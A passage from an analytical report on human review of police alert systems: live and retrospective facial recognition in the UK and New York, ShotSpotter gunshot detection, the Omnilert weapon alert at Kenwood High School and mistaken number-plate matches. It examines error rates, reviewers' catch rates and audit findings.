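London's early record fits this account fairly well, since reviewers accepted seven alerts in a row and six were wrong, but the Champions League record fits it badly. Fussey and colleagues acknowledge that some officers were sceptical, including one in South Wales who trusted the alerts less after seeing few correct ones. They also found that disagreements always ended in an attempt to stop the person in London, but not always in South Wales. This suggests that local practice is part of the explanation,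 because a general tendency to trust computers should have affected both forces.

Another, simpler explanation for London's many wrong stops is that reviewers may have thought a mistaken identity check does little harm and losing a violent suspect does a lot. A reviewer who thinks this will accept doubtful matches even without any particular faith in the software. In signal detection terms, such a reviewer is less cautious about stopping people, but not necessarily worse at comparing faces.

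Acceptance rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A police force could test whether the software's suggestion influences officers by showing two groups the same pairs of photographs and telling only one group that the software had matched them. If both groups accepted the same number of pairs as matches, the suggestion was probably not influencing them.

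## What do today's facial recognition deployments show?

The Metropolitan Police now has better software than it had in the first trials, and its reviewers see very few wrong alerts. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025, when police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. The system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

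If ten of the 2,077 alerts Jacques reported for that year were false and the rest correct, precision before review was 99.5%, or about 200 correct alerts for every wrong one. The first London trials may have produced as many as four wrong alerts for every correct one.

The table compares that year with more recent deployments. The 2026 totals are summed from the Metropolitan Police's deployment record up to 7 September. They are approximate because a few rows are inconsistent, and they include the last three months of the Croydon pilot.

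| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 99.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to September 2026 | about 4.1 million | about 2,400 | 13 | 99.5% |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | at least 174 | 1 | at least 99.4% |
| British Transport Police pilot | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

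In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police ran 24 operations and made 173 arrests. IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests* describes the force's first live deployments without a van, which used cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of a pedestrianised road. ThreatCluster's *Metropolitan Police achieves one arrest every 35 minutes*, which summarises the force's results, gives the number of faces scanned and reports one false alert. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 174 alerts in total.

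The British Transport Police pilot had a similarly low false alert rate, but its only alert was wrong, so its precision was zero and its reviewers had just one decision to make. In Western Australia, a system scanned 1.38 million faces and raised nine wrong alerts, about one for every 153,000 faces. A person reviewed each of the nine, but we can't tell from that alone how many they rejected.

### Better software and a higher threshold

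Human reviewers account for little of the fall in errors. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Volunteers walked through five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and the laboratory later replayed the video through the software with no one reviewing the matches.

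The false alert rate of 0.017% mentioned earlier, or about one in 6,000 people, came from this test, which used a watchlist of 10,000 images. The software recognised 89% of the people on the list. Earlier versions recognised 72% and raised a false alert for about one in 1,000 people, with watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000 images. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the watchlist, so with lists of the same length the newer version would have raised about a twentieth as many. Some of that improvement may come from a higher threshold, since the first London trials used 0.55.

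Mansfield also compared the volunteers with a much larger set of 178,000 images. The software falsely matched seven volunteers at a threshold of 0.60, one at 0.62 and none at 0.64. At 0.58 and 0.56 it made more false matches, which affected significantly more black volunteers than Asian or white ones.

The Metropolitan Police later raised its own threshold. It was 0.6 from January 2020 to June 2024, 0.62 for part of July 2024, and 0.64 from 25 July, according to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). From January to 10 September 2024, 2.1% of the force's alerts were false, and none of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year were false.

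At a false alert rate of 2.1%, nine or ten of those 453 alerts would be expected to be false, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 10,000, so luck is a poor explanation. The higher threshold is a better one, although the force also adopted a new policy on 11 September and its watchlists and locations kept changing. Even with the higher threshold, there were 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, because millions of passers-by will include some lookalikes that a test with volunteers misses.

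Other forces' alerts have also become more accurate. According to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, ten police forces had used live facial recognition 613 times since 2015. False alerts outnumbered correct ones every year from 2017 to 2020, but the reverse has been true every year since 2022.

The remaining errors may still fall unequally by race. BBC News reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in the year to September 2025 were black. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but significance depends on the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying share is about 44% to 97%. Even the low end is well above the black share of London's population, but perhaps not above the share among people who walked past the cameras or those on the watchlists.

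These ten cases are too few to show whether review made the imbalance better or worse. That would require comparing the people officers stopped with the people they left alone, and there were only six in one group and four in the other.

### How often do reviewers reject an alert?

Officers did not stop four of the ten people who were wrongly flagged. If reviewers caught these four errors, their catch rate was 40%, compared with about 53% in the first trials. But with only ten cases, the 95% range for the true catch rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so reviewers might miss most false alerts or catch most of them.

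Even 40% may be too high, because officers can accept an alert and then lose the person in the crowd, as they did in Soho in 2018, and that person would also go unstopped. Holgate and Farbey's count of 12 false alerts by October 2025 also includes four that led to no contact with the police. If these are the same four, officers approached both of the extra people and the catch rate was at most a third.

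It takes roughly 100 false alerts to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that reviewers catch. At ten false alerts a year, the force would need ten years to collect them, and by then it would probably have changed its software, its threshold and many of its reviewers.

The same records are more informative about how rarely reviewers reject alerts. Under the College of Policing's definitions, an alert that a reviewer rejects counts as false, even if the reviewer was mistaken. Only four alerts in the year to September 2025 were both recorded as false and not followed by a stop. So if the force followed those definitions, its reviewers rejected at most four of 2,077 alerts, or 0.2%. In the first trials, reviewers rejected 16 of 42 alerts, or 38%.

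The records show that reviewers wrongly rejected at most four correct alerts. But their checks also had little benefit, because accepting every alert would have led officers to make at most four more mistaken stops in 203 deployments.

The 2026 record suggests that reviewers may have rejected even fewer alerts. It lists 13 false alerts across about 250 deployments, all classed as "confirmed" and none as "unconfirmed". Under the College of Policing's definition, a false alert is confirmed only after officers approach the person. If the Metropolitan Police uses the word in the same way, officers approached all 13 people, and reviewers rejected no alerts from the images alone.

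A reviewer who caught more than 25% of false alerts would be unlikely to miss 13 in a row. This is the strongest sign in the current figures that review catches little, but it depends on what the force means by "confirmed". The force may sometimes confirm an error in another way, such as by comparing the images again afterwards.

The record also counts nearly 40 "unconfirmed" alerts as true. Even if all of these were wrong, precision would be about 98%. But officers may have no action to take after a correct match. About 36% of all alerts led to no action, including 12 of 15 in Tooting on 26 March. The record doesn't distinguish people whom officers stopped and released from people they never approached.

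*Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026), a government record from the port of Holyhead, counts incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions separately. Dividing the incorrect interventions by the incorrect alerts would show what share of false alerts led to an intervention. That share cannot be calculated yet, because two Holyhead entries covering more than 3,000 faces have no alerts and a third has only one, which was correct.

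Reviewers in London are rarely overloaded. On the second day of the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival weekend, the busiest site had 43 alerts in about eight and a half hours. If alerts arrive independently, the formula used earlier gives about a 4% chance of another alert during a 30-second review. False alerts are also rare, averaging one in every 19 deployments, which may make it hard for reviewers to keep looking for mistakes.

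### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past a Metropolitan Police facial recognition deployment near London Bridge station. Thompson, a black Londoner who was 39 when the High Court gave its judgment, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The system matched him to a photograph of his brother, whom police wanted for breach of bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson.

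Holgate and Farbey record that officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist. They still stopped him, questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They confirmed his identity from a photograph of his passport that he showed them on his phone. They ended the stop after considering information about his brother on the Police National Computer.

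Thompson told BBC News that the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive". He brought a legal claim in May 2024 and settled his complaint about the stop that December for a sum of money and terms on legal costs. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, continued to challenge the force's new policy, but the court rejected their challenge in April 2026.

The first check missed the false match, and the second corrected it only after the police had detained an innocent man. The reviewer's mistake is understandable, because close relatives are hard to tell apart by face. But the officers had noticed a reason for doubt and went ahead with the stop. More time to compare the two photographs would not necessarily have changed that. Checking the brother's police record first might have helped, if someone could have done it before Thompson walked away.

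Automation bias may explain why officers act on alerts they doubt, but doing so can also be reasonable when alerts are usually right. With 2.1% of alerts false at the time, a typical alert was about 47 times more likely to be right than wrong. An officer's doubt would have to be 47 times more common with wrong matches than with correct ones before a doubted alert was as likely to be wrong as right. As the software becomes more precise, a reviewer needs stronger evidence to justify overruling it. At the following year's precision, doubt would have to be about 200 times more common with wrong matches.

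Even odds may be the wrong standard for detaining someone, though. A passer-by can't see how accurate the system usually is, and needs the officer to take specific evidence of a mistake seriously. Officers with doubts could also watch the person or make more checks before deciding whether to step in.

Under the policy the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, officers are to assess every alert and not treat a stop as automatic, but there is a "general expectation" that they will engage with the person, subject to this assessment. Fussey and Murray found that a presumption to intervene had developed in practice during the first trials, and the force has now put something similar in writing. This default is sensible for a system that is right 99.5% of the time, but it means the reviewer has to find a reason not to engage.

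### What did the regulator check?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has audited several police forces' use of facial recognition. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave South Wales Police's live system its highest rating. The auditors rated 80% of the controls they examined high, 17% reasonable and 3% limited. They made six recommendations on live use. The force mainly needed to record more consistently how long it keeps data, review its policies regularly and improve their version control.

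The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. These methods can show that a force has a review procedure and that staff know about it, but not how often reviewers accept false alerts. The published findings include neither a catch rate nor a loss rate.

Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* quotes an ICO official as saying the police forces had "human oversight from trained staff" to reduce the risk of discrimination and avoid solely automated decisions. A trained reviewer's presence is enough to show that a decision is not formally automated, but whether the review reduces discrimination depends on which alerts the reviewer rejects.

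Essex Police identified possible accuracy and bias risks and paused live deployments before the regulator arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the ICO recommended that all forces routinely test for bias, whether it comes from the technology's design, its training data or the watchlist. That list does not include human reviewers, who could also introduce or reduce bias.

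The ICO published wider findings in August 2026, after auditing five forces. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, forces complied better in live use than in retrospective use, but needed better senior oversight, training and record-keeping. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* adds that they needed to check the accuracy of their systems and reduce the risk of bias. The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part.

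Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO intends its recommendations to guide every force that uses the technology. The point about training matters in London, where the Metropolitan Police offers training as one of its main assurances. After winning in court in April 2026, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that "every alert is reviewed by trained officers before any action is taken", as the force reported. Outsiders can test that assurance only if the force records who was trained and what the training covered.

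Refresher training may matter more now that false alerts are rare. Reviewers in the first trials had many to learn from, but a reviewer in 2026 could work for months without seeing one.

Even complete training records would not show that reviewers make good decisions. The audits mostly checked whether the conditions for oversight were in place. To measure how well reviewers decide, auditors would have to give them a mix of correct and false matches and count how many of each they accepted.

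### The arguments for and against

Police defend live facial recognition mainly by pointing to its results. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, the Metropolitan Police used it to make more than 2,100 arrests, and more than 1,400 people were charged or cautioned. One man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. In the year to September 2025, the force made about 160 arrests for each mistaken stop, and it says the mistaken stops all lasted less than five minutes.

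One case from Lewisham also shows that officers can find an offence that a correct match does not reveal. In July 2025, the system flagged a registered sex offender under a court order that banned him from hiding his internet history. Officers checked his phone or computer and found that he was using a private browser, and he went to prison.

Campaigners object to more than false alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025) called it "alarming" that police had scanned more than three million people in a year, and pointed out that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. The arrest figures support the second point, since the 962 arrests amount to 46% of the 2,077 alerts. The other matches were not necessarily wrong, because the watchlist also includes people under court conditions. A reviewer can therefore identify someone correctly and still send officers to a person who has done nothing new.

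In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology immediately. Garbett argues that unless the force publishes the full cost, it cannot prove that the technology does more for public safety than other methods could. This is a fair challenge, because arrest counts do not show how many of those arrests officers would have made without the technology.

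Even perfect review would not answer the objections that the cameras scan millions of people who are not on any list and that the cost is unclear. The police have good evidence that their alerts are accurate, but much weaker evidence that human review makes those alerts safer.

The Metropolitan Police is expanding its use of the technology, and Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported plans for the West End and Soho. If the force scanned ten times as many faces as in the year to September 2025, with the same error rate, it would have about 100 false alerts a year. If officers again stopped six in ten of those people, they would make about 60 mistaken stops. A year of alerts would then be enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate, provided the force recorded each decision before anyone approached the person.

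## What happened to reviewed gunshot and weapon alerts?

A gunshot alert is harder to check than a facial recognition match. A person flagged by facial recognition can show an officer a passport, which usually settles whether the match was right. With a gunshot alert, the sound is over before anyone reviews the alert, and the shooter may leave nothing for the police to find.

Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones to pick up possible gunfire. The sound reaches the microphones at slightly different times, and software uses these differences to calculate where it came from. The software also classifies the sound, for example as a gunshot or a firework. A human reviewer then confirms or changes that classification.

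The main gunshot detection system in the United States is SoundThinking's ShotSpotter. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) describes how it works in New York, which has more than 2,000 sensors. A company employee reviews each alert by listening to the recording and looking at the shape of the sound wave, the number of sensors that picked it up and the direction it came from. The company aims to finish each review in under 60 seconds.

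The company dismisses most of the sounds as something other than gunfire. The police receive an alert only if a human reviewer accepts a sound as a gunshot. The alert includes the number of shots and any sign of several shooters or an automatic weapon. The department's operations division passes it to the local precinct, and officers get it on their phones and may go to the scene.

### How many alerts led to evidence of a shooting?

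The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) compared alerts with police and emergency dispatch records from January 2020 to May 2021. Of 50,176 alerts that led to a dispatch, 9.1% produced evidence of a gun-related offence and 1,056 (2%) appeared to lead directly to an investigatory stop, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. Fox News reports 4,556 alerts with evidence but a total of 41,830 alerts, which would make the share 10.9%.

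In New York, the Comptroller's auditors examined the police department's tracking records for eight months in 2022 and 2023. An alert counted as a confirmed shooting if officers found physical evidence, such as a gun or bullet casings, or if there was video, a witness, a victim, an immediate arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. The share of alerts confirmed as shootings was 20% in July 2022, 17% in September 2022, and between 8% and 13% in each month from January to June 2023.

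The auditors looked at June 2023 more closely. Officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings. They classed 47 (5%) as unfounded, meaning they found another cause, such as firecrackers. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed because officers found no evidence either way.

Officers spent about 427 hours that month on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, time the auditors call a potential waste. That is too harsh if many of the unconfirmed alerts were for real shots, since the police would want to investigate those even if they found nothing.

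The police department defends the system partly by citing its speed. In June 2023, officers reached the scene of a ShotSpotter alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, 98 seconds faster than for 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. But the department measures response time from when it receives the alert, after the company's review. Including a one-minute review would reduce the difference to 38 seconds, although 911 callers also take time to dial and explain what they heard.

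Alerts can have consequences even when officers find nothing. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found evidence that the system had changed how some officers perceived and treated people in areas with frequent alerts. A false alert could therefore affect how officers treat someone they meet there on another day.

### Does missing evidence mean there was no shot?

After the Chicago findings, the company said its system was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). It also rejected the New York audit and argued that the auditors used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. TipRanks' *SoundThinking calls conclusions in NYC Comptroller audit report misleading* describes the company's 47-page formal reply. The New York police objected that the records cover only the first investigation at the scene and that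 the true number of shootings may be higher.

The objection is partly right, because an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false one. A revolver doesn't eject its casings when it fires, a bullet can land out of sight, and witnesses may not want to talk to the police. Precision in June 2023 was between 13%, if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real shots, and 95%, if all of them were. The higher figure is close to the company's.

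We can narrow this range by asking how often a real shot would have to leave evidence. If officers never confirm a false alert by mistake, then

$$\text{share confirmed} = \text{precision} \times \text{share of real shots that leave evidence}$$

The table applies this to June 2023, when the share confirmed was 13%.

| Share of real shots that leave evidence | Precision of the alerts |
|---|---|
| 13.4% | 97% |
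| 25% | 52% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 100% | 13% |

If precision was 97%, then in about six of every seven real shootings the police found no casing, video, victim or witness, and nobody called 911 to report a shooting. That is possible, particularly where people are used to gunfire and rarely call, but it is a lot to assume.

The July 2022 figure makes the company's reply harder to believe. Officers confirmed 20% of alerts that month, so even if every alert was correct, at least 20% of real shots left evidence. If that was also true in June 2023, when officers confirmed 13% of alerts, at most 65% of that month's alerts were correct (13 divided by 20). In the worst month of 2023, when officers confirmed 8%, at most 40% were correct. These limits would be too low if officers searched less thoroughly in 2023 or fewer witnesses came forward, but the company would need evidence that this happened.

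Later investigations could show whether some unconfirmed alerts were shootings, but the auditors found that the New York police did not track this. The police and the company could also test the system by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times, then sending the recordings to reviewers who do not know which is which.

### How good are the company's reviewers?

The share of alerts that officers confirm depends on both the software and the reviewer, so a low share doesn't mean that the reviewer adds nothing. Suppose that for every sound the company accepted in June 2023, it correctly dismissed nine others. If only the 122 confirmed alerts were real, the company would have stopped 8,460 false alerts and let through 818. It would have caught 91% of the false alerts, even though 13% of the alerts it accepted were real. To calculate the actual catch rate, auditors would need to know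 how many sounds the reviewers dismissed and what those sounds were.

There is more evidence about real shots that the company rejected. The New York contract distinguishes shootings the sensors missed from those they detected but a reviewer or the software dismissed. In Manhattan in 2022, the sensors missed 156 shootings, and the company wrongly dismissed another 57.

Manhattan had 1,518 alerts that year. If officers confirmed 8% to 20% of them, the range across the city in the sampled months, roughly 120 to 300 were confirmed shootings. The 57 wrong dismissals would then mean that 16% to 32% of real shootings were missed. This rough estimate combines the reviewers' mistakes with the software's, but it suggests that review can miss a substantial share of real shootings while letting many doubtful alerts through.

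The contract gives the company a reason to let doubtful alerts through. Its performance score is

$$\frac{\text{alerts sent}}{\text{alerts sent} + \text{shootings missed} + \text{shootings wrongly dismissed}}$$

and the target is 90%. If the company falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough. False alerts don't lower the score. They actually raise it, because every alert sent counts in its favour.

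In July 2022, for example, the company sent 95 alerts in Manhattan, and 18 shootings produced no alert, giving a score of 84%. Another 67 alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more shootings. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, in which the New York City Comptroller later refused to register an extension, says the contract gave the company a "significant incentive to over-report". When a reviewer is unsure whether a sound was a gunshot, the company can lose money if the reviewer rejects it but not if the reviewer accepts it. This doesn't prove that any reviewer accepted alerts to improve the score.

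### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

AI weapon detectors look for guns in camera footage, so their reviewers have an image to check. Baltimore County in Maryland uses one called Omnilert in all its public schools. The company's monitoring staff review possible weapons that the software flags and forward some to school security staff (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilert?*). The school staff then decide whether to call the police.

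Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At these rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts for the schools, fewer than four of which would require a call to the police. Some of the other alerts were not errors, because they showed replica weapons or other objects worth a closer look, but the district's reviewers could expect to cancel or settle nearly every alert themselves.

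On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and the software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. Police officers later arrived, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him, but found only the crisp packet.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

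| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Three officials reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived |

The company's reviewer made the first human mistake. A spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the monitoring team verified it and forwarded it within seconds. The company maintained that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who was shown the image by police, said it looked like a bag of crisps.

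The second review was correct. The school district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works with schools cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Omnilert had sent the district a short video as well as the image, which may have helped. The second review also had more people and more time than the first, so we can't tell from one case which of these differences mattered.

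### Why armed police still came

The district sent alerts and cancellations to school administrators only to keep them informed, and the principal was not supposed to decide whether the alert was real. But according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

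The alert also changed as people passed it on. The first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds more like something a witness saw than a possible weapon flagged by software. The police department sent armed officers even though ten of the fifteen people who received the original notification worked there and a police official had helped cancel it.

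WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. Cancelling an alert in Omnilert doesn't cancel a phone call someone has already made to the police. The police department said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. That may be true of the officers, but the department had better information than it gave them.

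Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. According to *Omnilert*, in which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law sets out their case, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active. A screenshot can't show a later cancellation. The students also allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four. No court has ruled on these claims.

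Some people, including Allen's grandfather, suspected that the software had picked him out because he is black. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and movement and does not consider race. A system can make more mistakes with one racial group even if nobody designed it to consider race, so comparing its error rates across racial groups would provide stronger evidence. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which nobody can determine by studying the software.

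### A rejection has to reach whoever acts

At Kenwood, the reviewers cancelled the alert in time, 11 minutes before the principal reported it and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. But at Romford in 2019, the control room rejected the match only after officers had stopped the schoolboy. A correct rejection can therefore fail because it comes too late or because it never reaches the person about to act.

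Cancelling the alert did not help the students at Kenwood, but rejecting an alert usually seems to prevent a police response in Baltimore County. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and almost none needed the police. The safety office can reliably prevent a police response only if nobody else who receives the alert can call the police.

Even a very small chance that a recipient will miss a cancellation and call the police adds up when many people receive each alert. If each of 15 recipients had a one in 10,000 chance of doing this, there would be about 1.5 mistaken calls for every 1,000 cancelled alerts. Better reviewers would not reduce that number, because the reviewer has already made the right decision in all these cases.

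Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false positives. He also described alerts about students with toy weapons, so he was evidently not counting those as false. His team can still ask a principal who a student is, but the principal doesn't have to interpret the alert.

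Sending alerts to fewer people weakens a safeguard, because a principal who sees a real gun might call the police after a security team has wrongly dismissed it. The Lawyers' Committee's proposals would keep some of that protection by letting people challenge a cancellation, though the designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone overrode it. The dispatch system would also log cancellations automatically. Dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending officers and would tell the officers that the call came from an AI alert.

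The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year, and have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. More training might have helped the principal, but a cancellation visible to the police dispatcher would have protected the students even if the principal had missed it.

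Human review of alerts offers no protection when the system fails to raise one. Matthews reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gun.

### Number plates that officers could have compared

Automatic number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, turn each plate into text and compare it with a list of plates the police want to find. An officer following a flagged car can often check the alert simply by reading the plate.

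Police in Plymouth, Minnesota, missed an error of this kind in June 2026. Techdirt's *false positives*, a collection of the site's posts on mistaken matches, retells the account of Joel Felder, a motoring journalist who was test-driving a Range Rover with New Jersey plates. Flock Safety cameras repeatedly flagged the plates as stolen. Four police cars boxed the Range Rover in at a shopping centre car park, and officers surrounded Felder and his wife with their hands on their guns.

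The stolen plate was 34 03 DTM, and the one on the Range Rover was 34 10 DTM. New Jersey prints the middle two digits smaller than the rest. Whoever entered the stolen plate left out those digits, and Flock's software did not read them on the Range Rover either, so both plates became 34 DTM. That entry could match up to 100 plates, only one of which was stolen.

The software had compared the two pieces of text correctly, but both were incomplete. An officer who read the whole plate would have seen two digits that were not in the alert. Those extra digits were a good reason to look up the original theft report before stopping anyone, although they would not have revealed the correct number of the stolen plate.

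Time pressure is a weak explanation here. The police had been receiving alerts about the car for days, although they kept losing track of it when Felder went home. Officers may have felt some urgency when they found the car, but someone could have checked the plate in any of the earlier photographs.

Techdirt also describes a Colorado case in which an officer had time to look at contrary evidence and refused. Police in Columbine Valley accused Chrisanna Elser of stealing a package after a plate reader recorded her truck near the scene. Elser had video from the truck that supported her account, but the officer at her door issued a summons without watching it. The plate reading may have been correct, but driving near the scene did not show that she stole the package.

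Discovering the mistake in Minnesota helped Felder but did not correct the stolen-plate entry. An officer told him that cameras had been tracking four other cars in the state that week with plates of the form 34 ## DTM. Those drivers could be stopped in the same way until the Los Angeles police corrected their original report and updated Flock's system.

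## Is the check better when nobody is in a hurry?

Police in Minnesota had days to read a number plate, and they still surrounded an innocent couple. Retrospective facial recognition is a broader test of whether reviewers mainly lack time. As with a live alert, the software suggests that two photographs show the same person, and a reviewer decides whether they do. But the reviewer can take hours or days, because the person isn't about to walk away. If reviewers still approve wrong matches, time pressure cannot be the only cause.

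A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. According to UK Parliament POST, the office that briefs MPs on science, British police compare this image with the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records. The software lists the most similar images, and an operator verifies any match before passing it to the investigating officers.

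New York's procedure has more steps. Under the city police department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (NYPD, 2026), software picks out possible matches from arrest and parole photographs. A trained investigator compares each one with the image of the unidentified person, feature by feature, including ears, hairline and scars. If one appears to match, other facial recognition investigators review it, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The detective on the case also runs a background check. The match report carries a notice that a match alone is not probable cause, the standard that US police must meet to arrest someone.

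### The arrest of Trevis Williams

In early 2025, New York police were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. A detective sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, the unit that normally runs these searches, and it found no match. A few hours later, the detective recorded a possible match from that unit. But *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter of complaint from the Legal Aid Society, which represented the arrested man, traced the match to the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division.

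Police arrested Trevis Williams that April. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall (188 cm), and he said the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 (168 cm), according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). He spent two days in jail, as Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) also reported. His lawyer said prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

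Someone comparing two faces could easily miss a 20 cm difference in height, however long they looked. But the victim had described the man, and it would have taken seconds to check that description and see that Williams did not fit it. How much time the reviewers had therefore mattered less than whether anyone used it to look at evidence other than the face.

Police also relied on an identification procedure that Legal Aid Society lawyers call "unduly suggestive", meaning that it steered the witness towards a particular person. Even a fair procedure would have been weak confirmation, because the software picks people who look like the person in the video, and a witness may pick them for the same reason. The police department says in its policy that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. This may be literally true in Williams's case, but the two pieces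 of evidence against him, the software's match and the witness's identification, were not independent.

Legal Aid does not know how the second unit found a match when the first could not. The second unit may have altered the image or searched other photographs. Either way, the first unit's negative result did not prevent the arrest. Similarly, officers with handsets at Romford could start a stop that the control room had rejected.

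Police can also get a match from outside the department. In June 2024, a fire marshal ran a suspect's photograph through facial recognition and sent the results to a detective. The judge wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not" under its own rules. Nothing in Legal Aid's account suggests that the match was wrong, but it bypassed the police department's reviewers.

### What did the New York watchdog find?

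The city's Department of Investigation, which includes an inspector general for the police, published a report on the police department's facial recognition policy on 17 November 2026. According to The Chief, the report found that the police largely comply with the law requiring them to publish their surveillance policies, but that there are gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping. The police said they were reviewing the report.

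CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a software vendor's summary of press coverage, reports that the Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025. It also reports that about a third of searches in the Intelligence Division did not get the supervisor's review that the policy requires.

CaraComp puts the number of unreviewed searches at about 8,700. That is a third of 26,000, but the 26,000 analyses came from the Facial Identification Section and the missing reviews were in the Intelligence Division, so the true number may be very different. Williams's match came from the Intelligence Division, though it is not clear whether a supervisor had approved it.

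Some of the unreviewed searches may have been urgent, since the policy allows searches to prevent an imminent attack, but it is harder to believe that a third of them were. The search that led to Williams was for a public lewdness case. Supervisors may also have made some checks without recording them.

A missing check matters only if it would have changed the outcome. The department could look for evidence of this by following up the division's matches and comparing error rates between those a supervisor approved and those no supervisor saw. If the rates were similar, approval might be adding little. The comparison would be imperfect, because supervisors may have skipped the cases that looked easiest.

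### Mistaking a lead for proof

The British government asked the police inspectorate to examine retrospective searches after tests found bias in the software. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the government said police were confident that their training, processes and working practices protected the public from that bias. So police were relying on people to make up for the software's bias.

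The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, give less reason for confidence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Police can use intelligence to decide where to look, but they need to make further enquiries before acting on it. Some investigators made too few enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action.

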